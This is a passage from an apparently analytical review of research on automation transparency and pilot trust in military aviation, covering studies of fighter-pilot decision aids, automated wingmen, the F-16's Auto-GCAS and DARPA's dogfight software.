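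Whether less checking is good depends on how often the planner is wrong. Sadler's scenarios varied the risk of the options but not the quality of the advice. Even when every airport was a bad choice, the planner recommended the best of them, so a pilot who skipped the check did not end up with a worse airport.

Suppose instead that a dispatcher has ten aircraft to divert and the planner is wrong once in 100 times. Each check takes 30 seconds and catches any mistake. If the dispatcher checks eight of the ten recommendations, the checks take four minutes and the chance that a wrong recommendation gets through is about 2 per cent. If convincing explanations persuade the dispatcher to check only four, the checks take two minutes and the chance rises to about 6 per cent. The explanations make up for the added risk only if reading them exposes some of the mistakes that a check would have caught.

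### Fighter pilots classifying unknown aircraft

Tove Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for Future Semi-Automated Systems* (2014), covers support systems for fighter pilots as well as partly automated cars. In one experiment, which she and her colleagues published separately that year, fighter pilots had to decide what kind of object they were looking at on a display. They worked with three versions:

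| Display | What the pilot saw | Nearest SAT levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text about the object, with no automated help | None |
| 2 | The same text and the software's suggested classification | Level 1 |
| 3 | The same again, with a graph of the sensor values behind the suggestion and uncertain values from past records | Levels 1 and 2, with the uncertainty from Level 3 |

The pilots classified the most objects correctly with the third display and trusted the system most when using it. But they took longer to decide with either automated display than with the text alone, and they reported slightly higher workload with the third. Their confidence in their decisions did not differ between displays.

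The Australian students, by contrast, decided faster with a full display than with a plain one. But the comparisons differ, because the students always had a recommendation, whereas Helldin's pilots also worked without one. A fighter pilot who can already read the raw data quickly may need extra time to reconcile it with the software's suggestion.

At the speeds assumed earlier, an aircraft approaching head-on gets 500 metres closer with each extra second. A pilot who is still far away can accept this delay in exchange for a more reliable identification, but at close range it could mean losing the first shot. Practice might shorten the delay. The pilots expected that such an aid would help them decide better and faster once they had trained with it for longer. This is only their opinion, but it fits the later finding that students needed a block or two of practice before the full display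 helped them.

The experiment added the sensor values and the uncertainty at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. But it is one of the few in which fighter pilots compared displays, and it does not support the claim that transparency takes no extra time.

### A wingman that promises support

In *Transparency in Autonomous Teammates* (2020), Panganiban, Matthews and Long studied messages from an automated wingman in a simulated combat mission in which participants acted as the pilot. Participants' workload was lower when the wingman's messages stated its intention to support them.

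An intention belongs to Level 1, but this one is closer to what Joseph Lyons calls the intentional model. It tells the pilot what the machine is there to do, but not what it will do next. Such a message takes about a second to read, and it could save work if the pilot would otherwise keep looking across to check that the wingman was still helping.

The same effect could be dangerous. In the invented radar attack, software that planned to arrive too late would have given the same assurance of support as software with a good plan. Lower workload is a benefit if the pilot has stopped doing only unnecessary checks, but a workload rating does not show whether the pilot has also stopped doing the check that would have exposed the error.

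### An artificial member of a helicopter crew

Some agents adjust their behaviour to the person's state, which makes them harder to predict. Brand and Schulte (2021) describe an assistant that acts as an additional crew member for military helicopter crews who operate several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. It identifies the crew's workload and their present and future tasks, then chooses how strongly to intervene. It may do nothing on one leg of the flight and take over a task on the next. A crew that does not know how it chooses could find it erratic.

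Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, used the SAT model to design what a workload-adaptive agent conveys to the crew. The design covered aircraft systems management and mission planning, which the crew and the agent do together. It drew on all three levels of the model to help people perceive, understand and anticipate the agent's support. In a simulated mission, situation awareness and performance improved. Answers to the trust questionnaires implied that the agent seemed more human-like, which is not the same as calibrated trust, because a crew can find an agent human-like whether it is right or wrong.

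Van de Merwe's review found the improvement in awareness on SAGAT but not on SART. The two measures can easily disagree, because SART subtracts the demand on attention. If a fuller display raises the rating for understanding from 15 to 17, and the extra reading raises the rating for demand from 10 to 12, the SART score stays the same although the crew understands more. People may also have known more without noticing it.

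SAGAT is the better evidence here, although, as with the squad robot, scores can rise simply because one group's display contains the answers. A gain is most informative when the questions also cover things the extra information did not mention, such as a threat on the other side of the valley.

This study is not among the four that the review lists as testing experts, so its result may not apply to trained crews. It also covers missions that last many minutes, so it provides little evidence about decisions with a ten-second deadline.

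### Confidence scores that mislead

The landing-site and helicopter studies examined what the display should contain. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) kept the display the same and varied how accurate its contents were. In an F-16 simulator, 28 people directed four uncrewed wingmen from a tablet mounted in the cockpit. Half were military pilots with about 1,600 flight hours on average, and the other half had little or no flying experience.

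Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes each against enemy air defences. Each mission contained five tracks, which were real targets or decoys. The software combined the wingmen's sensor readings into a confidence score between 0 and 100 per cent, and a score above 80 amounted to a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each wingman's readings to check the score. The display therefore gave a recommendation (Level 1) and a measure of certainty (part of Level 3), with some of the evidence (Level 2) on request. In two missions, some nearby fishing boats turned hostile, and participants had to steer around them.

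According to the paper's text, the scores were accurate for all five tracks in one mission and for none in another. In a third mission, they were inaccurate for the first three tracks and accurate for the last two, and in the fourth this order was reversed. After each decision, participants learned from the tablet whether they had been right.

Participants trusted the system more when its scores were more accurate. Their trust ratings during the missions, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.8 in the two missions where the scores were accurate throughout or only at first, and 2.4 in the other two. In those other two missions, participants also followed fewer recommendations, as they should have, but they still identified fewer tracks correctly. Noticing that the system was poor did not give them a better way to tell a target from a decoy.

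The design cannot show whether the first few recommendations anchored trust for the rest of the mission, as Scielzo and Lin think. When the first three of the five recommendations were wrong, most were wrong overall, so participants may have judged the system by its whole record. A mission with two good scores followed by three bad ones would separate these two explanations. The paper's table of missions lists such a sequence for one mission, and scores that were always wrong for another, but this contradicts the text. The text fits the results better, because if the table were correct, trust would have been high in a mission where every score was wrong.

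Other details limit how far the study's results apply to fighter pilots. The main results combine the pilots with the novices, although the pilots were generally more willing to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5) and were 17 years older on average. The missions allowed about three minutes per track, far longer than a pilot would have to stop a wingman's turn. The hostile boats did not reliably affect workload or performance, and the researchers suspect this was because the boats were not demanding enough.

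The study is still useful to designers of confidence displays because participants could check the score against the individual sensor readings. Scielzo and Lin report no analysis of whether participants who opened the readings caught more errors, which is the result designers would most want.

Participants' trust ratings during the mission were not significantly related to how well they did. Scores on a questionnaire after each mission correlated with correct identification (0.41) and compliance (0.48), but by then participants knew how all five decisions had turned out. The researchers also tried to measure trust with a wrist sensor, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of its signal, and a real cockpit might cause similar problems.

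### Reading trust from what pilots do

Another alternative to ratings is to observe the pilot. In *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, Donnot, Hauret and colleagues had four French military pilots fly a bombing mission in a Mirage 2000 simulator with a route planner called PathOptim. The pilots had to stay below 10,000 feet, avoid radar and reach the target on time.

PathOptim offered green, amber and red tracks. Green tracks kept away from missile sites as far as possible, red ones were the fastest even if they crossed a site's range, and amber ones were a compromise. The colours showed the reason for each route, so they covered some of Level 2 with almost no reading. New missile sites appeared during the flight, and the pilot had to refresh the planner to get a route around them. The planner could not account for soldiers with rocket launchers, and the pilots knew this before they flew.

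The researchers classified each use of the planner from recordings of the flight, eye movements and radio calls:

| What the pilot did | How the researchers classified it |
|---|---|
| Refreshed the planner and followed a track when it could help | Trust |
| Refreshed it but followed none of its tracks | Undertrust ("defiance") |
| Neither refreshed it nor followed a track when it could help | Undertrust ("distrust") |
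| Kept following an old track that needed refreshing | Overtrust |
| Refreshed it to deal with a threat it could not detect | Overtrust |

All four pilots bombed the target and survived. They followed one of the planner's tracks for 62 to 73 per cent of the flight, but the share of events that counted as trust ranged from 33 to 82 per cent, so pilots who spent similar amounts of time on its tracks relied on it in different ways. Four people are too few to estimate a general rate. The classification also treats a pilot who looks at the tracks and rejects them all as trusting too little, when the pilot may have seen a better option.

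The observation about old tracks adds something the three levels leave out, because a pilot can understand a plan, agree with its reasons and still follow it after it has stopped being right. Donnot and colleagues recommend that the software show the conditions under which its proposal stays valid, such as a track that is best only if the pilot is no more than five seconds late. In the radar attack, a similar mark could show when B would pass its turning point. The pilot would then know how much time was left to read the reasons, and could skip them if there was too little.

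Their other recommendations include making each proposal clear and unambiguous, so that the pilot decides faster, and having the software adapt to changes in the situation by itself. The second would have prevented pilots from following outdated tracks, but if the software redraws a route without warning, the new route may not be the one the pilot approved.

### One faulty drone among four

A pilot who supervises a formation of autonomous aircraft has to decide how far to trust each one and what one aircraft's mistake implies about the rest. Psychologists call it the "pull-down effect" when one unreliable part of a system lowers people's trust in all of it. Earlier evidence came from laboratory tasks, so Joseph Lyons and co-workers looked for the effect in fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment.

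Thirteen current and retired pilots of fighters such as the F-16 and F-35 sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and monitored four uncrewed wingmen. They had to report unusual behaviour and then choose one wingman to strike a ground target. Each pilot judged 24 wingmen over six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one wingman made errors.

The faulty wingman did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three. Dealing with it raised their workload, and pilots who trusted a wingman more tended to report less workload. The researchers also gave the wingmen different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, in case this helped pilots tell them apart, but it made no detectable difference.

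The experiment did not compare levels of transparency, and the pilots judged the wingmen from their behaviour. It suggests that experienced pilots can tell a bad aircraft from a good one without an explanation. However, their task was to look for errors, which made them more watchful than they might be in a mission where errors are rare. The sample is also small. If a faulty wingman lowered trust in its neighbours by half a standard deviation, a simple within-subject comparison of 13 people would find a significant difference less than 40 per cent of the time. Lyons told Dolan that the study needs replication.

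Unchanged trust in the other wingmen after one fails is also not always a success. It is the right response when the fault is confined to one aircraft, such as a damaged sensor. But wingmen of the same type may run the same software. If a defect in that software makes one of them mistake a decoy for a real radar, the other three have the defect too, and the pilot is wrong to go on trusting them. If, for example, three in ten faults come from shared software and the rest from damage to one aircraft, a single failure means a 30 per cent chance that the whole formation has the same fault.

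The pilot cannot tell from the aircraft's path alone whether the fault affects one wingman or all four. Level 2 information could therefore affect reliance on several agents at once. "Sensor damaged" on one wingman's symbol would give the pilot reason to stop using that wingman, whereas "cannot identify this type of radar" would be a reason to doubt all four. None of these studies tested such a message. The software would also have to diagnose its own fault correctly, which is least likely when the fault is in the software.

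### Handing work over to the machine

An agent can also take over part of the pilot's own work. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared ways of doing this with 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The desktop simulation had none of the motion or danger of flight, but it kept participants busy. They held a moving circle on a target with a joystick, managed fuel in several tanks, changed radio settings when they heard their callsign and had five seconds to press a button whenever a warning light came on.

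Software could take over any of the four tasks. It performed them about as well as a novice or slightly better, with a target score of 80 per cent (85 for the joystick task). A model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the software selected a task to automate, and when it fell below a lower limit, the software selected one to give back to the aviator.

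The researchers varied how tasks were handed over and what the display showed. With forced handover, the software took or returned the task itself. With voluntary handover, it suggested the handover by changing the colour of a switch, and the aviator decided. The opaque display showed only the switches. The transparent one added a panel with the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handover. The software could project workload five seconds ahead. The panel therefore partly covered all three SAT levels, though it showed more about the aviator's state than about the software's plans. The panel also let aviators adjust, within bounds, how the software decided, so it gave them some control as well as information. Each aviator completed a ten-minute block with each of the four combinations.

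Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and worsened multitasking and monitoring of the lights, and that opaque displays improved comprehension and projection. They advise designers to use opaque displays with voluntary handover by default, and to keep transparency for training, quiet phases or when the crew requests it.

Most of this does not match the averages in their own table. They put a minus sign on each performance score so that a higher number would always mean higher workload. The table below omits the minus signs, so a higher number is better in the first six rows.

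| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Fuel | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| SAGAT, comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT, projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
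| Gaze on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

With the transparent display, aviators multitasked more efficiently and did slightly better on the lights. Both differences were significant. Their average projection score more than doubled, from 0.29 to 0.63, while their average comprehension score fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Only the drop in comprehension fits the researchers' account. Workload ratings did not differ significantly, and the aviators' pupils, if anything, widened less with the transparent display.

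A lost minus sign may explain the contradiction. The main test combined ten measures using principal components analysis, which finds patterns in a set of measures but may give any pattern a positive or a negative direction, so anyone interpreting the combined score has to check its direction against the original measures. A second analysis, which looked for the mix of measures that best separates the two displays, agrees with the table. In that analysis, a higher score went with better comprehension and worse projection, and the opaque displays scored higher. The table itself may be wrong, but then the second analysis would have to contain the same error.

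If the table is right, the study supports something close to the opposite of its advice. The panel would have helped busy aviators divide their effort and anticipate events with no measurable rise in workload, though they would have had a somewhat poorer grasp of what the automation had been doing. The study would also be the best evidence so far that qualified aviators benefit from a fuller display while doing several things at once. Until someone resolves the contradiction, though, the study is not reliable evidence for or against transparency. The projection result is also narrow, since one of the sample questions asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which is very different from predicting where a wingman will be.

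The findings on handover are easier to accept. When aviators decided whether to hand over a task, their comprehension scores averaged 0.84, compared with 0.64 when the software decided, and their radio scores were 25 points higher. They scored slightly lower on questions about what was currently on the screen (0.56 against 0.64). Aviators probably remember agreeing to give up the fuel task, but if the software takes it without warning, they have to find out later.

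Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handover improved trust, based mostly on aviators spending less time looking at tasks while the software was doing them. After correction for multiple tests, this difference was significant only for the fuel task, and ratings of trust did not change. Looking less may show confidence, but software that scores 80 per cent still needs some watching, and the researchers did not measure whether the aviators looked at the right moments. Aviators who choose which tasks to hand over may also pick the ones they are content to leave unwatched.

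In a voluntary handover, an automated wingman proposes a change and waits for the pilot's answer, which takes attention that a forced change does not. In the Army simulation, an aviator who ignored the red switch kept the task and stayed busy. A wingman, however, may be flying towards a missile site while it waits, so its designers have to choose what it does if the pilot doesn't answer, and the pilot needs to learn that choice before the flight.

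## Evidence from aircraft in flight

The Army aviators who handed tasks to software did so at a desk, with no risk of crashing. Lyons studied the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which has been in service on the F-16 since 2014. It is much simpler than an autonomous wingman, but it has a transparency display and acts within seconds.

### A second and a half

Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path and compares that path with the height of the ground ahead. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot, according to Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*.

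The engineers' main problem was deciding when the system should intervene, because pilots hate unnecessary pull-ups. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety. The results gave the engineers a rule they could apply to any aircraft. An automatic recovery is acceptable if it starts no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

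This is not the same as 1.5 seconds before impact. If an aircraft flies at speed *v* in a dive of angle *γ* and pulls *n* g, the height it loses before it levels off is roughly

height lost = (v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, not counting the height lost while it rolls level and builds up to 5 g. The system would act at about 400 metres above flat ground, which is 3.2 seconds before impact at a descent rate of 125 metres per second.

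Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Pilots turned them off because of false alarms, an unconscious pilot could not respond, and a disoriented one might make the wrong manoeuvre. A study for the Pentagon in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of such crashes had not changed despite many warning systems. The engineers therefore let the software decide instead of giving the pilot better information.

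### What the chevrons show

When the system detects a possible collision, it shows the pilot two chevrons at the left and right of the head-up display, the glass screen in the pilot's forward view. The chevrons move inwards and meet at the 1.5-second limit, when the aircraft pulls up (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*).

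In the Army's terms, the chevrons give Level 1 information by showing that the system is about to act, and Level 3 information because the closing gap forecasts when. They don't show Level 2 information, such as which ridge the software is reacting to, or uncertainty. Chen and colleagues suggested combining Levels 1 and 3 for urgent decisions, and the chevrons do this in a combat aircraft. But the system acts for only one reason, which every pilot knows before take-off, while a wingman may turn north for any of a dozen reasons.

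The pilot can decide what to do from the time the chevrons appear until they meet. Koltai and colleagues give no figure for how long this lasts, but it presumably depends on the flight path, since a steady dive is easier to predict than a sudden roll towards the ground. The pilot can pull up early but does not have to respond, because the aircraft recovers automatically if the pilot does nothing.

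Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots, aged 28 to 65, who had all flown with the system before it entered service. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) draws on the same case study. The pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system, but they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability and the familiar manoeuvre.

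The pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Supporters argued that pilots could use them to recover before the software did. Opponents feared that pilots would use them to measure how close to the ground they could fly. Three of the 15 said having the system would change how pilots fly, and one said he was more comfortable flying lower with it. Pilots who developed the system tended to want the chevrons off, while those who tested it for operations tended to want them on.

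The Army's table of outcomes does not include this kind of misuse. The pilot accepts no wrong advice, and the system may work perfectly, but the aircraft has less margin than before. A laboratory task that ends when the participant accepts or rejects a plan cannot detect this misuse.

Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would compare the altitudes flown by pilots who saw the chevrons and pilots who did not. The field evidence includes pilots' opinions of the chevrons but no such comparison, so it does not show how the chevrons changed their flying.

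### Three years of questions to F-16 pilots

Eleven of the test pilots also plotted their first and latest trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. Most began by trusting it too little and ended just below the line where trust equals capability. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as calibration with some healthy scepticism remaining. But the pilots rated both trust and capability themselves, and they rated their early trust from memory. The graph therefore shows that their trust came close to matching their own opinion of the system, which may differ from its actual reliability.

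The researchers then studied the system in ordinary squadrons. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year, and Lyons's slides summarise all three.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
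| Pilots who had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Knowledge of the system | Little, with much confusion | Growing | System understandable and part of pilot training |
| Chevrons | Viewed very positively | Had become predictable | Part of training and operations for strafing |

The chevrons were on the display in all three years, and pilots liked them from the start, when trust was lowest. Their presence therefore cannot explain why trust rose, although practice in reading them may have contributed. Lyons credits the system's performance and the stories of rescued pilots. The turning point was a video of the system saving a student. Pilots also gained experience of the manoeuvre from a related function that let them start a recovery themselves.

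The system's record gives pilots good reason to trust it. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably as of a later date. But these figures count only successes. To judge whether pilots' trust was calibrated, researchers would also need to know how often the system failed or intervened needlessly, and whether pilots trusted it less in conditions where it performed worse. A video of one rescue, however persuasive, gives pilots little information about either.

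Ho and colleagues judged from their interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately in the first year. However, some units flew with the system off that year, and others turned it off for formation flights. The rise in trust probably corrected some of this disuse, but how much is uncertain, because fewer pilots took part each year and it is unclear from Lyons's slides whether they were the same ones. If sceptics were more likely to drop out, trust would seem to rise even if nobody changed their mind.

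Ho and colleagues also found that the anticipation cue could change how pilots fly, as some test pilots had feared. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in strafing, in which they dive to fire the gun at a ground target. They may have learned to break off when the chevrons appeared, which is safe, or to dive until the chevrons were nearly touching. Only flight records of how low pilots went before and after they got the system could show which.

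### When software flies the dogfight

Auto-GCAS controls the aircraft for a few seconds, whereas software in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew a whole dogfight with a pilot on board. The test aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, fought crewed F-16s over California in 2023 (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over one second apart.

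Safety pilots on board could disengage the software but never had to during the dogfights, so the dogfights provided no cases in which a pilot had to catch a dangerous mistake. Even if all 21 test flights had included a dogfight, zero disengagements would be compatible with a true disengagement rate as high as 13 per cent per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so a pilot's experience of one version may have been a poor guide to the next.

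The programme's larger aim was for the pilot to do other work while the software fought. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) asked whether researchers could measure trust during such a fight without pausing to question the pilot. In nine live-flight scenarios, nine evaluation pilots worked on a mission management task while monitoring an agent that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight.

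Highland and colleagues recorded three possible signs of trust:

- whether the pilot disengaged the agent
- the cross-check ratio, a measure of how much the pilot checked on the agent
- the pilot's mental workload, measured in real time

The researchers validated these signs of trust against traditional trust ratings, so the signs partly reflect what pilots say about their trust. However, the researchers had not yet sorted the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, and left that to future work.

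Inferring a pilot's trust from gaze and workload is difficult. An eye tracker can show that a pilot rarely checks on the agent, but not whether the agent is good enough to justify this. Workload is ambiguous too, because a close fight may raise it however much the pilot trusts the software. In the master's thesis *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify the phases of combat that raise or lower workload, and the effects of distance, relative position and the information in the cockpit. A system that measures trust in real time would have to account for those effects before treating a rise in workload as a fall in trust.

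### Deciding whether trust is misplaced

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) gives Okamura and Yamada's definition of misplaced trust. The slides are from SoarTech, a company that was designing displays for dogfight software. The definition compares three probabilities: that the agent will succeed (P_auto), that the pilot would succeed by flying manually (P_man), and the pilot's own estimate of the agent's chances (P_trust).

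Overtrust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

Undertrust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot would win 60 per cent of a certain type of fight and believes that the agent would win 80 per cent. If the agent would really win 50 per cent, the pilot overtrusts it and should take over. If the agent would win 65 per cent, the pilot's estimate is still too high, but leaving the agent in control is the right decision, so the definition does not count the error as overtrust.

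To apply the definition to Highland and colleagues' measures, researchers would need to know how well the agent and the pilot would each do in the fight at hand. Nine fights give only a rough estimate, since a pilot whose true success rate is 60 per cent would typically score about 16 points above or below it by chance. Researchers would also have to convert the amount of checking into a value of P_trust, because gaze is not a probability.

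### Telling the pilot who is winning

Taylor's team designed cues for pilots to use while software flies the aircraft, and based them partly on interviews with pilots. The cues appeared on a simulated helmet display, so they stayed in view when the pilot looked around. SoarTech built them in virtual reality, and they had not yet been put in an aircraft when Taylor presented them in June 2022.

| Cue | Where the information comes from | Nearest SAT levels |
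|---|---|---|
| A pointer to O, N or D (offensive, neutral or defensive), with the trend | The dogfight software's own assessment | Level 1, and part of Level 2 |
| "W30: 75", a 75 per cent chance of winning in the next 30 seconds | A separate assessor that uses the software's past performance in similar situations | Level 3 |
| The direction and strength of a coming hard manoeuvre, with a spoken warning above a set load | The software's plan for the next few seconds | Levels 1 and 3 |
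| Orange or green ring | Whether the software or the pilot is in control | Level 1 |

Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. Taylor's slides report opinions but don't include scores or the number of pilots.

The indicator probably appeals to pilots because they already think about a dogfight in these terms, so it takes little effort to read. It can also expose the software's mistakes. A pilot who sees an enemy behind the aircraft while the pointer is on O knows at once that the software has misread the fight. The pilot can check the indicator against the view outside, much as the storm symbols on the map allowed a check in the Australian vehicle task.

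The win estimate had more problems. Taylor says that it was challenging to compute, has to be reliable to be useful, and should probably combine the software's self-assessment with the outside assessor's. It is also hard for a pilot to check, because showing that fights marked "75" are really won only 60 per cent of the time would take about 70 comparable fights, and a pilot sees the outcome of one. The remaining 25 per cent is ambiguous as well. A pilot might take over if it consists mostly of defeats, but wait if it consists mostly of fights still undecided after 30 seconds.

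The outside assessor is still a good idea because its record of similar fights is separate from the software's own judgement. That record is useful only while the current fight resembles the earlier ones, which may not be the case if the enemy uses a new tactic.

The manoeuvre warning was not fully working when pilots tried it. Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, where the pilot would feel the load of a hard turn. Desktop studies cannot measure how much it helps a pilot who is bent over another display to know that such a turn is coming.

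Two of Taylor's lessons concern the software behind the display. Different dogfight programs did not produce equivalent data, so a cue designed for one might not be available from another. The programs reassessed the fight many times a second, so designers had to slow the display to a speed that people can follow. Slowing the display can make it lag. For example, a display that shows the average of the last two seconds lags a steady change by about one second, in which an aircraft turning at 7 g swings through 16 degrees.

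### Directing the pilot's attention

All these cues give the pilot more to look at. In work published in January 2026, Smith, of Edwards Air Force Base, and Schnell, of the University of Iowa, tried to help pilots decide when to look. A contract from the Air Combat Evolution programme paid for part of it.

In Smith and Schnell's study, pilots flew in a real aircraft during live air combat manoeuvres, but the agents' control was simulated. The pilots did non-flying tasks related to the combat scenario, with and without what the paper's abstract calls a "novel attention calibration system". Smith and Schnell measured where the pilots looked, their head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, overall task performance and trust rose and workload fell.

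The abstract doesn't report the sample size, effect sizes or how the system directed attention. An invented example shows how such a system could help. Suppose a pilot glances at the agent for one second at regular intervals and must see a dangerous mistake within two seconds of its start, and that four-fifths of the mistakes occur in the dangerous fifth of the flight.

| Pilot's habit | Time spent watching the agent | Mistakes seen in time |
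|---|---|---|
| A glance every 12 seconds | 8% | 25% |
| A glance every 7.5 seconds | 13% | 40% |
| A glance every 3 seconds | 33% | 100% |
| Every 3 seconds in the dangerous phases, every 12 seconds otherwise | 13% | 85% |

A pilot who moves glances to the dangerous phases catches more than twice as many mistakes as one who spaces them evenly, and spends no more time watching. But the gain depends on the system correctly identifying the dangerous phases. If all the mistakes came in the supposedly quiet phases, the pilot would see only 25 per cent of them, fewer than with even spacing.

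Smith and Schnell's results do not show whether pilots' trust became better calibrated or only higher. If their system drew pilots' eyes to the agent at the right moments, pilots would have less to worry about in between, do their other tasks better and reasonably trust the arrangement more. But until the agent made a mistake, a system that merely encouraged pilots to stop watching it would also lower their workload, improve their other tasks and raise their trust.

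Researchers could separate these explanations by also measuring what share of the agent's mistakes pilots catch in time, with and without the system, and how much pilots trust agents of different quality. Simulated control makes both measurements possible in principle, because an experimenter can script an agent's mistakes without letting unreliable software fly the aircraft.

The study also does not show which SAT level helps, because a cue to look at the agent now is a different kind of help from a statement of what the agent is doing or why. It does suggest that busy pilots may sometimes need a good moment to look rather than a fuller display.

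### Many hours, few mistakes

Flight research can follow trust for far longer than a laboratory session can. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023 on an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. It treats trust as something that forms, holds or declines as conditions change, and examines how those changes affect people's behaviour. In the F-16 studies, units switched the system off, stories spread between squadrons and pilots began using a cue for strafing. These developments took months or years, so a study of students using a display for an hour would miss them.

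Flight also involves real danger, heavy physical loads and experienced pilots. But it produces very few of the agent mistakes that researchers need to study reliance. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one engagement out of 50. If each of Highland's nine pilots flew all nine scenarios, the agent would be expected to make one or two mistakes in the 81 engagements, with about a one in five chance of making none. To estimate to within ten percentage points the share of mistakes that pilots catch, researchers would need about 80 mistakes, or some 4,000 engagements. By comparison, the Australian students each saw 50 wrong recommendations in an afternoon.

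The participants are also unusual. Koltai and colleagues warn that their test pilots may have favoured a system they had helped to develop, and that pilots without this history might react differently. The nine evaluation pilots were not representative of a fighter squadron either.

Outsiders see only part of what the services learn. According to Lyons, Auto-GCAS activations outside testing were largely unknown even inside the Air Force until data from the field study reached those responsible. His team also questioned about 70 F-22 pilots at the request of Air Combat Command, but his slides report only the F-16 results.

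## Showing information before, after or on request

F-16 pilots can use the chevrons without an explanation in flight because they learned the explanation on the ground. They could also learn some of the reasons for an autonomous wingman's actions there, and would then have less to read in a fight. Other researchers have let users ask for the reasons, or have written software that decides when to show them.

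### Miller's argument

In *Delegation and transparency*, the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller (2014) argued that transparency makes no sense if it means knowing everything the automation does and why. People hand work to automation to save mental effort, and following all its actions and reasons would use up the effort saved. This problem is worst when people are busiest, which is also when they need the automation most.

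Miller's solution is based on how people delegate. A supervisor explains the aim to a subordinate and they agree on a plan. After that, brief messages are enough, because both know what the messages refer to. Effective teams in high-risk work often talk less than weaker ones. Miller later proposed moving much of an agent's explanation to mission planning and debriefing, when the supervisor has attention to spare.

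In his example, a supervisor and a subordinate agree on a reconnaissance mission with an hour's flight to the area and an hour's search. If the subordinate finds a target, it will watch it for another hour. Otherwise, it will leave. Forty-five minutes in, the supervisor knows without any message that the subordinate is still on its way, why it is going there and that the search should begin in 15 minutes. The plan has supplied information at all three of the Army's levels.

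The display has to keep showing the agent's current status or, more sparingly, only its departures from the plan. The supervisor also needs to learn of unexpected events, such as a fuel leak, and may want an occasional confirmation that all is going as agreed. Knowing the plan lets the supervisor interpret these short messages. For example, if the agent reports after two hours that it is watching, the supervisor can infer that it found a target.

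Miller also borrows an idea from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues, who hold that people need an explanation only where their understanding of the task differs from the agent's. In the invented radar attack, the difference that affects the route is whether the missile battery still exists. An ideal display would show the pilot only that assumption, but the agent can't single it out because it has no record of the radio call. It can only mark the facts most likely to be out of date, such as the 40-minute-old report.

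The evidence for moving the explanation is indirect. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefing improved performance by about 25 per cent on average, but these debriefings were among people, with no autonomous agent explaining itself. Miller had not tested his proposal when he made it, and he left open how much planning is worthwhile. He also concedes that an explanation after the event comes too late to correct the decision it concerns. It helps with later decisions if the agent still behaves the same way. The software in the X-62A changed so much between flights that a debriefing might have described a version the pilot would not fly with again.

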